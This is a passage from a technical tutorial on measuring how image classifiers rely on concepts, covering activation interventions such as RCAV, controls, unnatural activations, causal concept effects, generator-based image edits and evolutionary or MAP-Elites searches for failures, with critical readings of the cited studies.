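Concepts can also interact. Suppose the logit is the larger of two numbers, one for stripes and one for a mane, and both are 1. Removing either concept alone leaves the logit at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. A tester who removes one concept at a time would conclude that neither matters. The tester can detect the interaction by changing two concepts together and comparing the effect with the sum of their separate effects.

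### Four ways to change the activations

The simplest intervention adds a step of length $\alpha$ along the unit vector $v$:

$$a'=a+\alpha v.$$

To remove a concept by projection, the tester subtracts everything that lies along $v$:

$$a'=a-(a\cdot v)\,v.$$

This sets the projection $a\cdot v$ to zero, which need not be its value in pictures without the concept. If unstriped pictures have an average projection of 5, the removal goes too far. It is safer to set the projection to a reference value $r$:

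$$a'=a+(r-a\cdot v)\,v.$$

In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) take the reference value from the average of examples with or without the concept, or from a high or low quantile for a stronger change.

In the fourth intervention, the tester approximates the activations as a weighted sum of concept vectors, $a\approx\sum_i u_iw_i$, then changes a coefficient $u_i$ and recomputes the sum. The sum leaves out any part of the activations that the concept vectors do not capture, so the fair comparison is with the reconstruction from the unchanged coefficients, not with the original activations.

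A classifier's weights may be good for reading a concept but poor for changing it. In the earlier brightness example, stripes added 1 to the first activation and nothing to the second, while the best separator pointed along $(1,-0.83)$. Projecting out the separator removes only 59% of what stripes add to the first activation, and it adds 0.49 to the second. With a vector $w$ for reading and a direction $s$ for writing, the tester can instead use

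$$a'=a+\frac{r-w\cdot a}{w\cdot s}\,s,$$

where $r$ is now a reference value for $w\cdot a$. In the example, with $s=(1,0)$ and $r=0$, this removes the whole contribution of the stripes.

Later computation may undo even a perfect linear removal. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) erased a measure of spatial extent so that no linear predictor could recover it from the average over the input's tokens. After one more attention step, which passes information between tokens, the measure was nearly as easy to decode as before the erasure. The erasure did not constrain the individual tokens, so the network could rebuild the linear signal from the information they still contained. A network may therefore still rely on a concept even if removing it leaves the output unchanged.

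### Step length and controls

A natural step length is the distance between the average projections of examples with and without the concept. If the direction is the difference of means, this step adds $\mu_+-\mu_-$. Recording the logit at a quarter, half and all of this distance shows whether it changes linearly.

Pfau and colleagues instead suggest choosing $\alpha$ so that class probabilities change by 0.001 to 0.1. This rule fixes the size of the effect, not the amount of the concept. If a tester applied it to each concept separately, the effects would no longer be comparable, and a concept with no effect would get a very large step.

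Any large enough disturbance changes the output, so the tester needs control steps of equal length in other directions. Vectors drawn at random from the whole space are a weak control, because many point in directions where real activations hardly vary and may have no effect on the later layers. Directions fitted to shuffled labels are better, since they are differences between real activations. Pfau and colleagues tried both kinds on the shark control from the previous section. Before correction for multiple tests, 40% of the results were significant against random vectors, compared with 13% against shuffled directions.

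*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) compared removing a feature with two controls: removing a random subspace of the same dimension, and applying a removal fitted after shuffling which feature values were paired with which recordings. Removing subspaces of the same dimension can still change the activations by different amounts. In a layer with 2,048 activations, projecting out one random direction typically changes the activations by about 2% of their length, while projecting out a concept direction may change them much more. A matched control subtracts $(a\cdot v)\,u$ from the activations $a$, where $v$ is the concept direction and $u$ is the random direction, both of unit length, so that both changes have the same length.

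### RCAV and its two benchmarks

Pfau and colleagues built a full test on finite steps, called Robust Concept Activation Vectors (RCAV). For each concept, they fit a logistic regression to 100–300 examples, with examples of the other concepts as the comparison set. They then take a step along its weights and measure the change in the probability $p_k$ of class $k$:

$$s_k(x)=p_k\bigl(f(x)+\alpha v\bigr)-p_k\bigl(f(x)\bigr).$$

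The score for a class is the share of its images with $s_k(x)\ge 0$, minus 0.5. The permutation test from the previous section determines whether the score is significant, and it stops early once enough shuffled directions have matched the real score to rule out significance.

The permutation test explains most of the drop in false alarms, but the finite step seems to help too. For sharks and texture, the permutation test passed 60% of TCAV's scores and 13% of RCAV's.

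To find out whether the scores are right for individual images, Pfau and colleagues needed networks with a known sensitivity. They trained Inception-v3, an image classifier, on two altered datasets:

- **Clothing.** Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothes. They replaced the surfaces with textures, so that every T-shirt had spirals, every other shirt had zigzags, and the remaining classes had dots or stripes. The known sensitivity was the change in the prediction when they blended a garment's texture partway towards another one, for example 10% of the way from spirals to zigzags.
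- **Tissue.** CAMELYON16 contains microscope images of lymph nodes. They raised the contrast of cancerous tissue only, so that contrast became a shortcut. The known sensitivity was the change in the prediction when they altered an image's contrast by 3%, which is almost invisible.

They then checked how often each method correctly ranked two images by sensitivity. They also labelled the most sensitive quarter of the images and computed the AUROC, the chance that an image from this quarter scores higher than one from the rest. Random guessing would rank 50% of pairs correctly and give an AUROC of 0.5.

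| Method | Clothing: pairs in order | Clothing: AUROC | Tissue: pairs in order | Tissue: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCAV | 64% | 0.77 | 92% | 0.94 |
| TCAV | 53% | 0.51 | 45% | 0.55 |

Pfau and colleagues conclude that TCAV's sensitivities for single images are no better than chance, because the gradient is a poor approximation even for small changes. Their appendix weakens both parts of this conclusion. The tissue figures come from an early layer. At three deeper layers, TCAV ordered 68–70% of pairs correctly, though RCAV still did better, with 83–91%.

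The explanation also conflicts with their test of step lengths. For steps from 0.1 to 10, the average change in probability grew almost in proportion to the step length. With a step of 0.1, which closely approximates a gradient, RCAV's AUROC was still 0.93. The finite step therefore cannot explain most of the gap.

A more likely cause is that their version of TCAV uses the cosine between the gradient and the concept direction, which discards the gradient's length. In a network with two classes, the probability of class 1 changes at the rate $p_1(1-p_1)(S_1-S_2)$. The factor $p_1(1-p_1)$ is 0.25 for an image with a probability of 0.5 and about 0.01 for one with a probability of 0.99. The same change in the logits therefore moves the first image's probability about 25 times as much, but the cosine does not reflect this difference.

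RCAV did much worse on clothing, where it worked at only two layers. Pfau and colleagues suggest that this is because textures do not move the activations in one consistent direction. By their measure, a single direction captured 24–44% of the changes in the clothing network and 37–84% in the tissue network. This can only be part of the reason, because RCAV still ordered 89% of pairs correctly at the tissue layer where a single direction captured 37% of the changes.

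### Later evidence on finite steps

Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, also found finite steps more useful than gradients for single images. They trained 20 classifiers of five animals, each with one shortcut planted in its training set, such as all the dogs standing in snow. For misclassified images of dogs without snow, they ranked about 150 concepts by how much adding each one raised the probability of "dog". The planted concept was among the top three for 91% of images on average, compared with 0.3% using gradient sensitivities and 2% using random picks.

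The gap probably arises because each step was as long as the largest amount of that concept in the data, and because the ranking used probabilities, which also depend on the other classes. The curvature of the logit cannot be the reason here either, because the test changed the activations of a ResNet18's penultimate layer, and the logits are a linear function of that layer.

Later work therefore supports using realistic steps, but the evidence that curvature makes them necessary is weaker than Pfau and colleagues suggest. The choice of vector has changed more clearly. Following Pahde and colleagues, Doumanoglou and colleagues run the RCAV test with steps along an estimate of the direction in which the concept moves the activations, instead of along the classifier's weights.

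### Contrastive Concept Importance

A concept can raise the logits of two classes at once and so do little to decide between them. In July 2026, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, proposed a score for the margin $M=h_k-h_j$ between a target class $k$ and a rival $j$. They split a ResNet50's activations for the target class into ten concept vectors, using a factorisation in which all vectors and coefficients are non-negative. An image with coefficients $u$ then gets a score for each concept:

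$$C_i=u_i\int_0^1\frac{\partial M}{\partial u_i}(\tau u)\,d\tau.$$

The integral averages the gradient over a straight path from no concepts ($\tau=0$) to the actual image ($\tau=1$), which avoids the problem of saturation. On the S-shaped curve above, the slope at 6 gives the concept a contribution of $6\times0.02=0.12$, while the integral gives the full 3.98.

In the main example, the network distinguishes beagles from English foxhounds. One concept taken from beagle pictures had a strongly negative score, so it favoured the foxhound. Another was important for "beagle" in general but much less so for this choice, because it raised the logits for both breeds. Changing the top two concepts also shifted the margin between dogs and everything else, which suggests that they partly represent dogs in general.

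To check the scores, Visser and colleagues deleted concepts in order of score and measured the margin. They did this both by changing coefficients and by projecting concept vectors out of the original activations. Across 202 pairs of classes, projecting out the top two concepts in the contrastive ranking moved the margin further in the expected direction than projecting out the top two in a random ranking. It also moved the margin further than using a ranking by importance for the target class alone, especially for concepts that favoured the rival.

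These tests are less independent than they look. Visser and colleagues work at the penultimate layer, where the margin is linear, so the score reduces to

$$C_i=u_i\,(\omega_k-\omega_j)\cdot w_i,$$

where $\omega_k$ and $\omega_j$ are the output weights of the two classes. Projecting out $w_i$ changes the margin by

$$-\frac{(a\cdot w_i)\,(\omega_k-\omega_j)\cdot w_i}{\lVert w_i\rVert^2}.$$

Since $a\cdot w_i$ cannot be negative, deleting a single concept must move the margin in the direction opposite to the sign of its score. The tests do show that the ranking holds despite reconstruction errors. Visser and colleagues give these errors as a reason not to take the size of the scores literally. A test at an earlier layer would be more informative. Also, an algorithm produces the concepts, so a person still has to work out what each one stands for.

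### Setting individual neurons

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2025), in *On Modifying the Perception of a Neural Network*, edit individual neurons instead of moving the activations along a direction. They select neurons whose activations barely overlap between inputs with and without the concept, and choose the cutoff on a small validation set. To insert the concept, they set each of these neurons to its median activation over the examples with the concept, and to remove it, they use the median over the examples without it.

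The main test uses drawings of trains, and logical rules determine the correct output after each change. For example, a train with both a passenger car and a reinforced car is a war train, which belongs to type A. If a train has only the passenger car, inserting "reinforced car" should change the output to type A. Setting the activations of 11 to 21 of the network's roughly two million neurons gave the expected output in 91–100% of cases, depending on the concept and the kind of change. On photographs of traffic signs, inserting or removing a black symbol or a black band worked about as well.

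The experiment on ImageNet is closer to ordinary use. When de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite covered the faces of Rhodesian ridgebacks, a dog breed, the accuracy of a pretrained network on that class fell from 70% to 36%. With the faces still covered, setting 109 neurons to their values for "ridgeback face" raised accuracy to 64%.

This is consistent with a network that relies on the face, but the neurons may represent the breed as a whole. All the example faces belonged to ridgebacks, and most of the neurons selected in the train network were in its later layers. Setting neurons that represent "ridgeback" would raise the accuracy whatever the network had used to recognise the dog. Inserting the faces of other breeds, or setting the same number of other neurons, would help distinguish the two explanations.

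### Activations that no input produces

All these interventions can create activations that no input would produce, and the network's response to them may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions on language models push activations outside their natural range. Setting individual neurons will almost certainly do this eventually. For example, if the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of one point with the second coordinate of another can give a point 1.41 from the centre.

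Leaving the natural range is harmless if the later layers ignore the difference. Grant and colleagues also construct a circuit in which it is not. The circuit has four activations and assigns class A when this score is positive:

$$[0.75a_1+0.25a_2+0.5a_4-0.5]_++[a_2-0.5]_++[a_1+a_2-a_3-a_4]_+.$$

The brackets turn negative values into zero. Inputs of class A produce $(1,0,1,0)$ or $(0,1,1,0)$, and inputs of class B produce $(0,0,1,0)$ or $(0,0,1,1)$. The difference of means is $(0.5,0.5,0,-0.5)$, and adding it to $(0,0,1,0)$ gives a score of 0.5. The class changes to A as expected, but only through the third bracket, which is zero for every natural input.

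One response is to bound the step. Abid and colleagues don't allow a step to add a concept that is already present, or to give an image more of a concept than any training image has. Without these limits, their method attributed a mistake on a dog picture to a lack of water, although the picture showed water. In the circuit, such a bound would have prevented the error. The largest projection of a natural activation onto the difference-of-means direction is about 0.58, and $(0,0,1,0)$ reaches it after two thirds of the step, exactly where the third bracket is about to become positive. But a bound on one direction cannot rule out unnatural combinations with the other activations.

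Another reply is to compare the altered activations with real ones. Grant and colleagues suggest projecting the altered activations onto the averages of real class A activations, after which the circuit no longer assigns class A. This remedy is doubtful because an average of real activations can itself be unnatural. The midpoint of the two real class A activations, $(0.5,0.5,1,0)$, also has a score of 0.

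Measuring the distance to real activations does not work well either. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models and recorded which successful interventions depended on them. In a task about gendered pronouns, the distance to the nearest real activation identified these interventions with an AUROC of 0.21–0.46, worse than guessing, because they tended to lie closer to real activations than genuine successes did.

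A check on the later layers worked better. Liu and Chen reran each intervention while keeping every later neuron within its range on natural inputs with the same output, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. The check's AUROC was 0.82–1.00 when the planted pathway drove individual neurons out of their range. It fell to 0.39–0.70 in the three larger models when only the combination of neuron values was unnatural.

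In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on neurons outside their range, and at most 0.2% did when the intervention added a difference of means. This is reassuring about simple steps, but the check detected no more than 2.6% of the planted pathways that used unnatural combinations, and image classifiers may behave differently. Directions that an optimiser has chosen for their effect on the output are more suspect. In the pronoun task, when a pathway could push neurons out of their range, 81–100% of these directions' successes went through it.

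The strongest reply is to check that the intervention agrees with an edit to the input. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measure this as the share of the edit's effect that a change in the activations reproduces:

$$W=\frac{h_k(f(x))-h_k(a')}{h_k(f(x))-h_k(f(x'))}.$$

Here $x'$ is the image without the concept and $a'$ is the altered activation. Backgrounds or accompanying objects were removed from pictures of birds and cars. At each layer, the activations at the object's position were then replaced with those from the edited picture. This reproduced much of the edit's effect in early layers but little beyond about 60% of the network's depth, because the object's influence had spread to other positions. This limit applies only to local changes, since replacing the activations at every position gives $W=1$ at any layer. A tester who alters one region of a late layer and sees no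 effect should therefore not conclude that the network ignores the concept.

The average effects of changing the activations and editing the input can agree by accident, so the tester should compare the two effects image by image, as in the RCAV benchmarks. A change in the activations that works through the wrong pathway may well change the class, but its effects are unlikely to be large and small on the same images as the edit's. A few dozen edited inputs are usually enough for this comparison, and the tester can then change only the activations for the rest, which takes less work.

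## Changing a concept in images, by editing and by evolutionary search

Editing the image avoids the unnatural activations that moving along a concept direction can create, but it can have side effects. A tool used to remove a car may also change the road, and a search for images that confuse a classifier may find images that would also confuse a person.

### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the causal concept effect as the average output with the concept set to present, minus the average output with it set to absent:

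$$\mathrm{CaCE}=\mathbb{E}[p_k(x)\mid do(c=1)]-\mathbb{E}[p_k(x)\mid do(c=0)].$$

Here $p_k(x)$ is the probability of class $k$, and $do$ again marks a concept that the tester sets by hand. This is reliance averaged over images, measured in probabilities instead of logits. Its value depends on how the images are made, since pasting the same car into every street may have a different effect from adding cars where they would normally stand. The definition also assumes that one concept can change alone, which is impossible for concepts that exclude each other, such as night and day.

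A small example shows why the intervention matters. Suppose there are 100 horizontal bars, 60 red and 40 green, and 100 vertical bars, 40 red and 60 green. A classifier ignores colour and gives "horizontal" a probability of 1 for horizontal bars and 0 for vertical ones. Its average output is 0.6 for red bars and 0.4 for green bars, so comparing the two groups suggests an effect of 0.2. Recolouring the bars does not change the classifier's outputs, so the causal concept effect is 0.

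Now suppose that 99% of horizontal bars and 1% of vertical bars are red, and that the classifier adds 0.42 to its output for a horizontal bar and 0.58 for a red one. Recolouring a bar changes the output by 0.58, but the average outputs for red and non-red bars differ by $0.42\times0.98+0.58=0.99$.

Goyal and colleagues trained real networks on such bars. They also trained networks to tell bathrooms from showers after pasting an object into some of the photographs. In both cases they could change the concept exactly:

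| Pictures | Concept's share in the two classes | Causal effect | Difference between groups | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Bars | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Scenes | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Scenes | 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| Scenes | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

They conclude that TCAV reports correlations and overestimates the concept's importance. The explanation is plausible, because a direction for "red" fitted to such pictures would partly represent "horizontal". But a TCAV score does not measure the size of an effect, so a score of 1.00 is compatible with a positive effect of any size. Only the first row clearly conflicts with the causal effect, and even there a small change in the logit could leave a probability near 0 or 1 almost unchanged. Within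 each dataset, TCAV ranks the networks correctly, but so does the simple difference between groups, because reliance and correlation rise together in these tests.

Effects of opposite sign can cancel in the average, as they can in the TCAV score, so a tester should also record the change for each image.

### Estimating the effect with a generator

For ordinary photographs, Goyal and colleagues approximate the edit with a variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers called a code, and its decoder turns a code back into a picture. Their decoder also receives the class label and the concept label. They estimate the effect either by drawing random codes and decoding each twice, with the concept label on and off, or by encoding a real picture and decoding it with the concept label flipped.

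When the correlation was strongest, the estimates from random codes were 0.59 for bars and 0.65 for scenes, close to the true values. The estimates from real pictures were only 0.30 and 0.35, possibly because the pictures' codes still contained the concept, so flipping the label removed only part of it.

Goyal and colleagues propose two checks on the generator and ran both on coloured digits. The first treats the class itself as the concept, which should have a large effect. The measured effect was 0.152. The maximum is 0.2, because moving all the probability from one digit to another changes two of the ten probabilities by 1. The second check uses a randomly assigned label, and its effect was 0.003, close to the expected zero. This check is easy to pass, since nothing in training makes the decoder change the image in response to a random label. A harder test would use a concept that often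 accompanies another one in the training data but is known not to affect the classifier's output.

### How testers edit images now

Current image editors follow written instructions, which makes it much easier to change a concept in a photograph. Many are diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time. Such a model can edit a photograph by adding noise, which destroys detail but keeps the rough layout, and then removing the noise while following the instruction. Adding more noise allows larger changes but preserves less of the original.

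The guidance can also come from the classifier under test. *FiRe* (2026) edits faces and chest X-rays this way, using masks to keep the changes local. With an earlier method's masks, edits that added a smile left scattered changes and artefacts elsewhere in the face. Unlike a concept test, a classifier-guided edit finds a change that moves the output, and someone still has to work out which concept changed.

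*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) builds a layer of named concepts into the diffusion model so that a user can switch them on and off. The method preserves correlations between features, which makes the images more realistic but makes it harder to measure a classifier's reliance on a single concept. If beards and neckties usually occur together, editing one may also change the other.

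The tester can check where the picture changed, whichever editing tool was used. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026), a study of models that combine vision and language, uses a detector to outline the object named in the instruction. It then requires enough change in colour or structure inside the outline and little outside it. If the edit adds an object, the detector has to outline it in the edited picture, since the original does not contain it. The check works well for an object such as a car but poorly for a concept such as lighting, which affects the whole picture.

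### Generated concepts and removed concepts

Image generators can also supply the examples that define a concept. In *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) compared generated examples with real ones for 41 concepts, including textures, materials and objects. Three generators each produced 200 pictures per concept. The team estimated concept directions in four ImageNet classifiers, using differences of means averaged over positions.

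The average cosine similarity between generated and real directions was 0.54–0.59, depending on the image model. By concept, it ranged from 0.16–0.31 for cast iron to 0.73–0.84 for steeples. Sampling error and differences between real photographs account for some of the gap, but the main problem seems to be that the generated pictures lack variety. In CLIP, a network that places images and text in a common space, real pictures of a concept had an average similarity of 0.74 to each other and 0.67–0.71 to generated ones, while generated pictures had a similarity of 0.86–0.91 to each other. This lack of variety also makes generated directions look unusually stable when the tester refits them.

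Astolfi and colleagues then used an image editor to remove each concept from photographs of a related class, such as grass from pictures of golf balls. They measured importance with Visual-TCAV, a variant of TCAV that includes the size of a concept's influence. Removing the concept lowered the importance score by 0.031 on average when the concept directions came from real examples, but only by 0.013–0.016 when they came from generated ones. The relative gap could be smaller, because the averages don't account for how high each score was before the edit.

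With real examples, a larger fall in importance usually accompanied a larger fall in the class's probability, with a rank correlation of 0.656. Astolfi and colleagues take this as evidence that the removal worked. The correlation is also encouraging for the importance score, but a clumsy edit could produce it too. Removing the sphere from a golf ball or the honeycomb pattern from a honeycomb destroys most of the object, so importance and probability should both fall whatever the classifier relies on. Making a similar-sized edit to something irrelevant would help tell the two explanations apart.

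### Moving one control of a generator

A tester who doesn't yet know which concepts matter can move a generator's controls and watch the classifier. Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, do this with a tool called Detect. It uses StyleGAN, a generator that builds pictures from 9,088 numbers called style channels. Early channels mostly affect shape and pose, and later ones affect colour and texture. For each picture, Detect follows these steps:

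1. Generate the picture and record the classifier's logit for the target class.
2. Compute the gradient of this logit with respect to the channels, and select those with the largest values in each layer.
3. Move each selected channel alone by a fixed step, in the direction that should lower the logit.
4. Keep the channels that lower the logit by more than 40%.
5. Show a vision-language model the original, the changed picture and a map of the difference, and ask whether the change concerns the task.

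If a change to the eyebrows lowers the logit for "glasses", the classifier may be using the eyebrows as a shortcut.

Chen and colleagues compared two classifiers that recognise glasses with over 99% accuracy. One was a ResNet50 trained fully on the task, and the other was SWAG, a vision transformer with only its last layers trained on it. Of the influential channels, 65% concerned glasses in ResNet50 and 41% in SWAG. SWAG responded more to overall properties such as lighting and face width, while ResNet50 responded more to details such as eyebrow height and clothing.

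The difference between the shares is less certain than it looks, partly because they include only channels that influenced more than one picture. This excludes 356 of SWAG's 524 influential changes but only 133 of ResNet50's 548. The 40% rule is also easier to meet for uncertain predictions, because a logit of 0.5 has to fall by only 0.2, while a logit of 10 has to fall by 4. One channel can also change several features at once. When a channel clearly altered the glasses and slightly altered the eyebrows, Chen and colleagues counted it as relevant to the task, so they may have missed some shortcuts.

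### Following failures down a tree of features

*SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) starts from concepts that an expert arranges in a tree. "Vehicle in front", for example, branches into type and colour, and colour branches into green, blue and others. A diffusion model edits pictures according to the top feature. A vision-language model then describes what changed in the pictures that caused failures, and the most common descriptions become the features for the next round. In one test this process added teal, which the expert had not listed.

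The experiments covered a driving controller, a rover's object detector and a system that marks rocks in images of Mars, so none of the results concerns an ordinary image classifier. Each experiment started with 100 pictures that the system handled correctly, and the diffusion model edited each picture ten times per feature. The driving controller must not accelerate when a vehicle is close ahead in its lane. It broke this rule in 39.7% of tests that made the vehicle green, 11.3% of those that made it blue and 10.5% of those that turned it into a truck.

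On average, 16.3% of tests exposed a failure. This average overstates how often an edit causes a failure, because it leaves out most of the cases in which changing the top feature caused none. As controls, those cases show that the editor's traces alone do not always disturb the controller. For each of four driving rules, 1,000 background changes caused no failures.

Of the edited pictures, 93.4% still met the rule's condition, such as a vehicle close ahead. The true figure may be higher, because the classifiers that checked most of these pictures were only about 95% accurate. But the check doesn't rule out other changes, so an edit could make the vehicle green, also darken the road, and still pass.

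### Evolutionary search for a newcomer

In the methods so far, the tester or a gradient chooses each change. An evolutionary search instead tries many candidates and builds new ones from the best. The candidates form a population, and each has a genome, the list of numbers or symbols that describes it. A fitness function scores every candidate. In each generation, the algorithm:

- selects parents, for example by drawing three candidates at random and taking the fittest
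- combines two parents by crossover, copying part of the genome from each
- mutates the result by changing a few entries at random
- scores the new candidates and decides which ones survive.

Suppose two parents have the genomes $(0.2,-1.1,0.7,1.5)$ and $(-0.4,0.3,1.0,-0.8)$. Two-point crossover can take the middle two numbers from the second parent and the rest from the first, giving $(0.2,0.3,1.0,1.5)$. A mutation might then change 0.3 to −0.3. If the child scores well, it is likely to become a parent.

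The algorithm uses only the score of each candidate, so it works when there is no usable gradient, as with program text. However, it requires many evaluations.

### Searching a generator's codes

A search over pixels would produce mostly noise. Using a generator's code, also called a latent vector, as the genome avoids this because every candidate decodes to something like a picture. Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, searched codes of 100 numbers for handwritten digits and 80 for small colour pictures of objects. Their generators also take a class label, so one could set the label to 3 and search for versions that the classifier gets wrong.

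They tried two fitness functions, both of which the search raises. Let $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ be the highest and second-highest class probabilities, and let $p_k$ be the probability of the class they asked for:

$$F_1=1-p_{(1)},\qquad F_2=2-\bigl(p_{(1)}-p_{(2)}\bigr)-p_k.$$

A few cases show what each function rewards:

| Classifier's output | $F_1$ | $F_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Certain of the right class | 0 | 0 |
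| Certain of one wrong class | 0 | 1 |
| Right class and one wrong class, 0.5 each | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Two wrong classes, 0.5 each | 0.5 | 2 |
| Ten classes, 0.1 each | 0.9 | 1.9 |

$F_1$ gives a confident mistake no more credit than a confident correct answer. $F_2$ gives it some credit, but still prefers indecision.

Nesmachnow and Toutouh ran each search 30 times per class for 400 generations, with populations of 50 for digits and 100 for objects. The classifier misread 24% of the generated digits with $F_1$ and 35% with $F_2$. For objects, the shares were 58% and 75%. They also compared the $F_2$ search with a local search, which mutates one candidate at a time and restarts when it stops improving. With the same number of evaluations, the evolutionary search found 28% more misread digits and 36% more misread objects.

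These percentages are not error rates for ordinary pictures, because the search moves towards pictures that are hard for the classifier. They also count every picture made during the search. Child pictures resemble their parents, so thousands of misclassified pictures may share one cause.

More seriously, the classifier may not have been wrong. Nesmachnow and Toutouh state that people would classify all the pictures correctly, but they describe no test with people. The classifier labelled most of the misclassified aeroplanes as birds or cats. At 32 × 32 pixels, a generator could easily produce an aeroplane that people would also mistake for a bird.

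The search can also move outside the range that the generator learned. A code of 100 standard normal numbers has a length of about 10, rarely below 8 or above 12. If mutation adds another standard normal number to every entry, the expected length rises to about 14. Neither fitness function penalises this. A tester can limit the length of the code or pull it towards the average code, which is called truncation. Stronger truncation usually gives cleaner but less varied pictures. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, compared random truncation with mixing two codes and searching for the right proportion. Mixing found more faults, and its pictures were more varied and more often valid.

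Both $F_1$ and $F_2$ reward confusion, not dependence on a concept. For a concept test, a generator $G(z,c)$ that takes a code $z$ and a concept label $c$ allows a more suitable fitness function:

$$F(z)=h_k\bigl(f(G(z,1))\bigr)-h_k\bigl(f(G(z,0))\bigr).$$

This search looks for the picture in which adding the concept raises the logit most. Its result is a worst case, so it is weak evidence of the average effect.

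### Filling a grid of features

A search for the highest fitness often finds many versions of the same failure. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) introduced an alternative called MAP-Elites, which divides the possible solutions into cells by their features and keeps the best one in each cell. *DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) applied it to a classifier of handwritten digits.

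To find suitable features, three of them labelled 630 digits by eye and looked for measurements that correlated with their labels. They measured boldness by the number of light pixels (correlation 0.67), discontinuity by the distance between separate parts of the digit (0.90), and rotation by the slope of a line fitted to the digit (0.43). They dropped smoothness because people disagreed about it and no measurement matched their labels.

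The genome is a set of points that define the curves of the digit, which keeps the strokes smooth. The algorithm picks a random filled cell, moves the points of its digit slightly, and measures the features of the result to find its cell. The new digit takes the cell if it is empty or if the new digit has a lower value of

$$p_{\text{right}}-p_{\text{best wrong}},$$

which is negative when the classifier makes a mistake.

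One hour of search from 900 images of fives produced between 1,163 and 7,292 misread digits on average, depending on the pair of features. In the same time, DeepJanus, which looks for pairs of similar inputs with different outcomes, found 43, and DLFuzz, which changes pixels, found 111. More usefully, the failures covered more than 100 cells of the map for every pair of features. The maps showed that thin digits leaning left were very likely to be misread, and that the classifier tended to confuse bold fives with sixes or nines when part of the stroke closed into a circle.

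The failure rate in a cell describes the digits that the search visited, most of which descend from other difficult digits. A random thin, left-leaning five may be much easier to classify. A cell also doesn't isolate a concept, because its digits can share other features, such as a missing stroke. To test whether thinness causes the failures, the tester should take ordinary fives and change only their thickness.

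Later work uses the same kind of map in other settings. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) sorts simulated roads by features such as the number of turns and the sharpest curve, and looks for roads on which a self-driving car leaves its lane. *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) searches StyleGAN2 for faces that vary in attributes such as age and hair length. It scores each face by how well it matches a text description. It doesn't test a classifier, but a tester could use a classifier's error as the score instead. The harder version of the search has seven attributes, and a plain grid with 25 levels for each, as in the digit maps, would need 6.1 billion cells.

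### Combinations of changes

The number of possible combinations of changes quickly becomes too large to test them all. Three changes at six levels each, counting "no change" as a level, give 216 combinations. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) run only the tests with one or two changes and predict the results of the rest. They work with changes such as blur, brightness and zoom, but the same reasoning applies to concepts.

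If the changes act independently, their success rates multiply. A classifier that is correct on 90%, 80% and 70% of pictures under three separate changes should be correct on $0.9\times0.8\times0.7=50.4\%$ under all three. Arif and colleagues compare this prediction with the results for pairs of changes. Where independence fails, they train a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on the results for single changes and pairs. On five image and language tasks, the method predicted results for three and four changes with an overall error below 7%, using 60–80% fewer runs of the classifier.

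The independence rule also helps interpret the driving results. Mozumder and colleagues conclude that combined changes make the controller more vulnerable, but their figures don't clearly support this:

| Combined changes | Failures, each alone | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green and truck | 39.7% and 10.5% | 46.0% | 25.5% |
| Lighting and traffic-light pole | 29.1% and 26.7% | 48.0% | 51.3% |

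Lighting and the pole together caused about as many failures as two independent changes would. The green truck caused fewer failures than a green vehicle alone, so the truck's shape may have partly offset its colour, or the editor may have drawn a different green.

The success rate under two changes together can differ from the product of their separate rates even if the network does not combine the concepts. For example, if the separate rates are 90% and 80%, and every picture that fails under the first change also fails under the second, the rate for both together is 80%, not 72%. Comparing all four versions of each picture (neither change, each one alone, and both) avoids this problem.

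### When a search is better than a fixed edit

A fixed edit is better for estimating how strongly a classifier relies on a known concept, because it makes the same change to every image and the effects can be averaged. A search is better when failures are rare, when they need an unusual combination of features, or when the tester doesn't know which concept to try. One clear failure can be enough to reject a classifier for a dangerous task, but finding none is weaker evidence for accepting it, since the generator may be unable to produce the images that would make it fail.

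Using a gradient can make a search much faster. Chen and colleagues compared Detect with Mimicry, which mixes the codes of different classes and improves the mixture with a population-based search. For glasses, Detect took about 1.3 seconds per test and Mimicry took 97, and Detect changed the images less. For a car detector, however, Mimicry came closer to the point where the prediction changes. Some outputs may depend on several features at once, and moving one channel at a time cannot find such combinations.

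The effect measured during a search is too large because the search selects for large effects. Suppose a concept has no average effect, but edits change the logit at random with a standard deviation of 0.5. The largest of 20,000 independent changes would be about four standard deviations above zero, an apparent effect of 2.0. The tester should therefore use the search only to propose a concept, then measure its effect with fixed edits on new pictures.

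### Artefacts and adversarial examples

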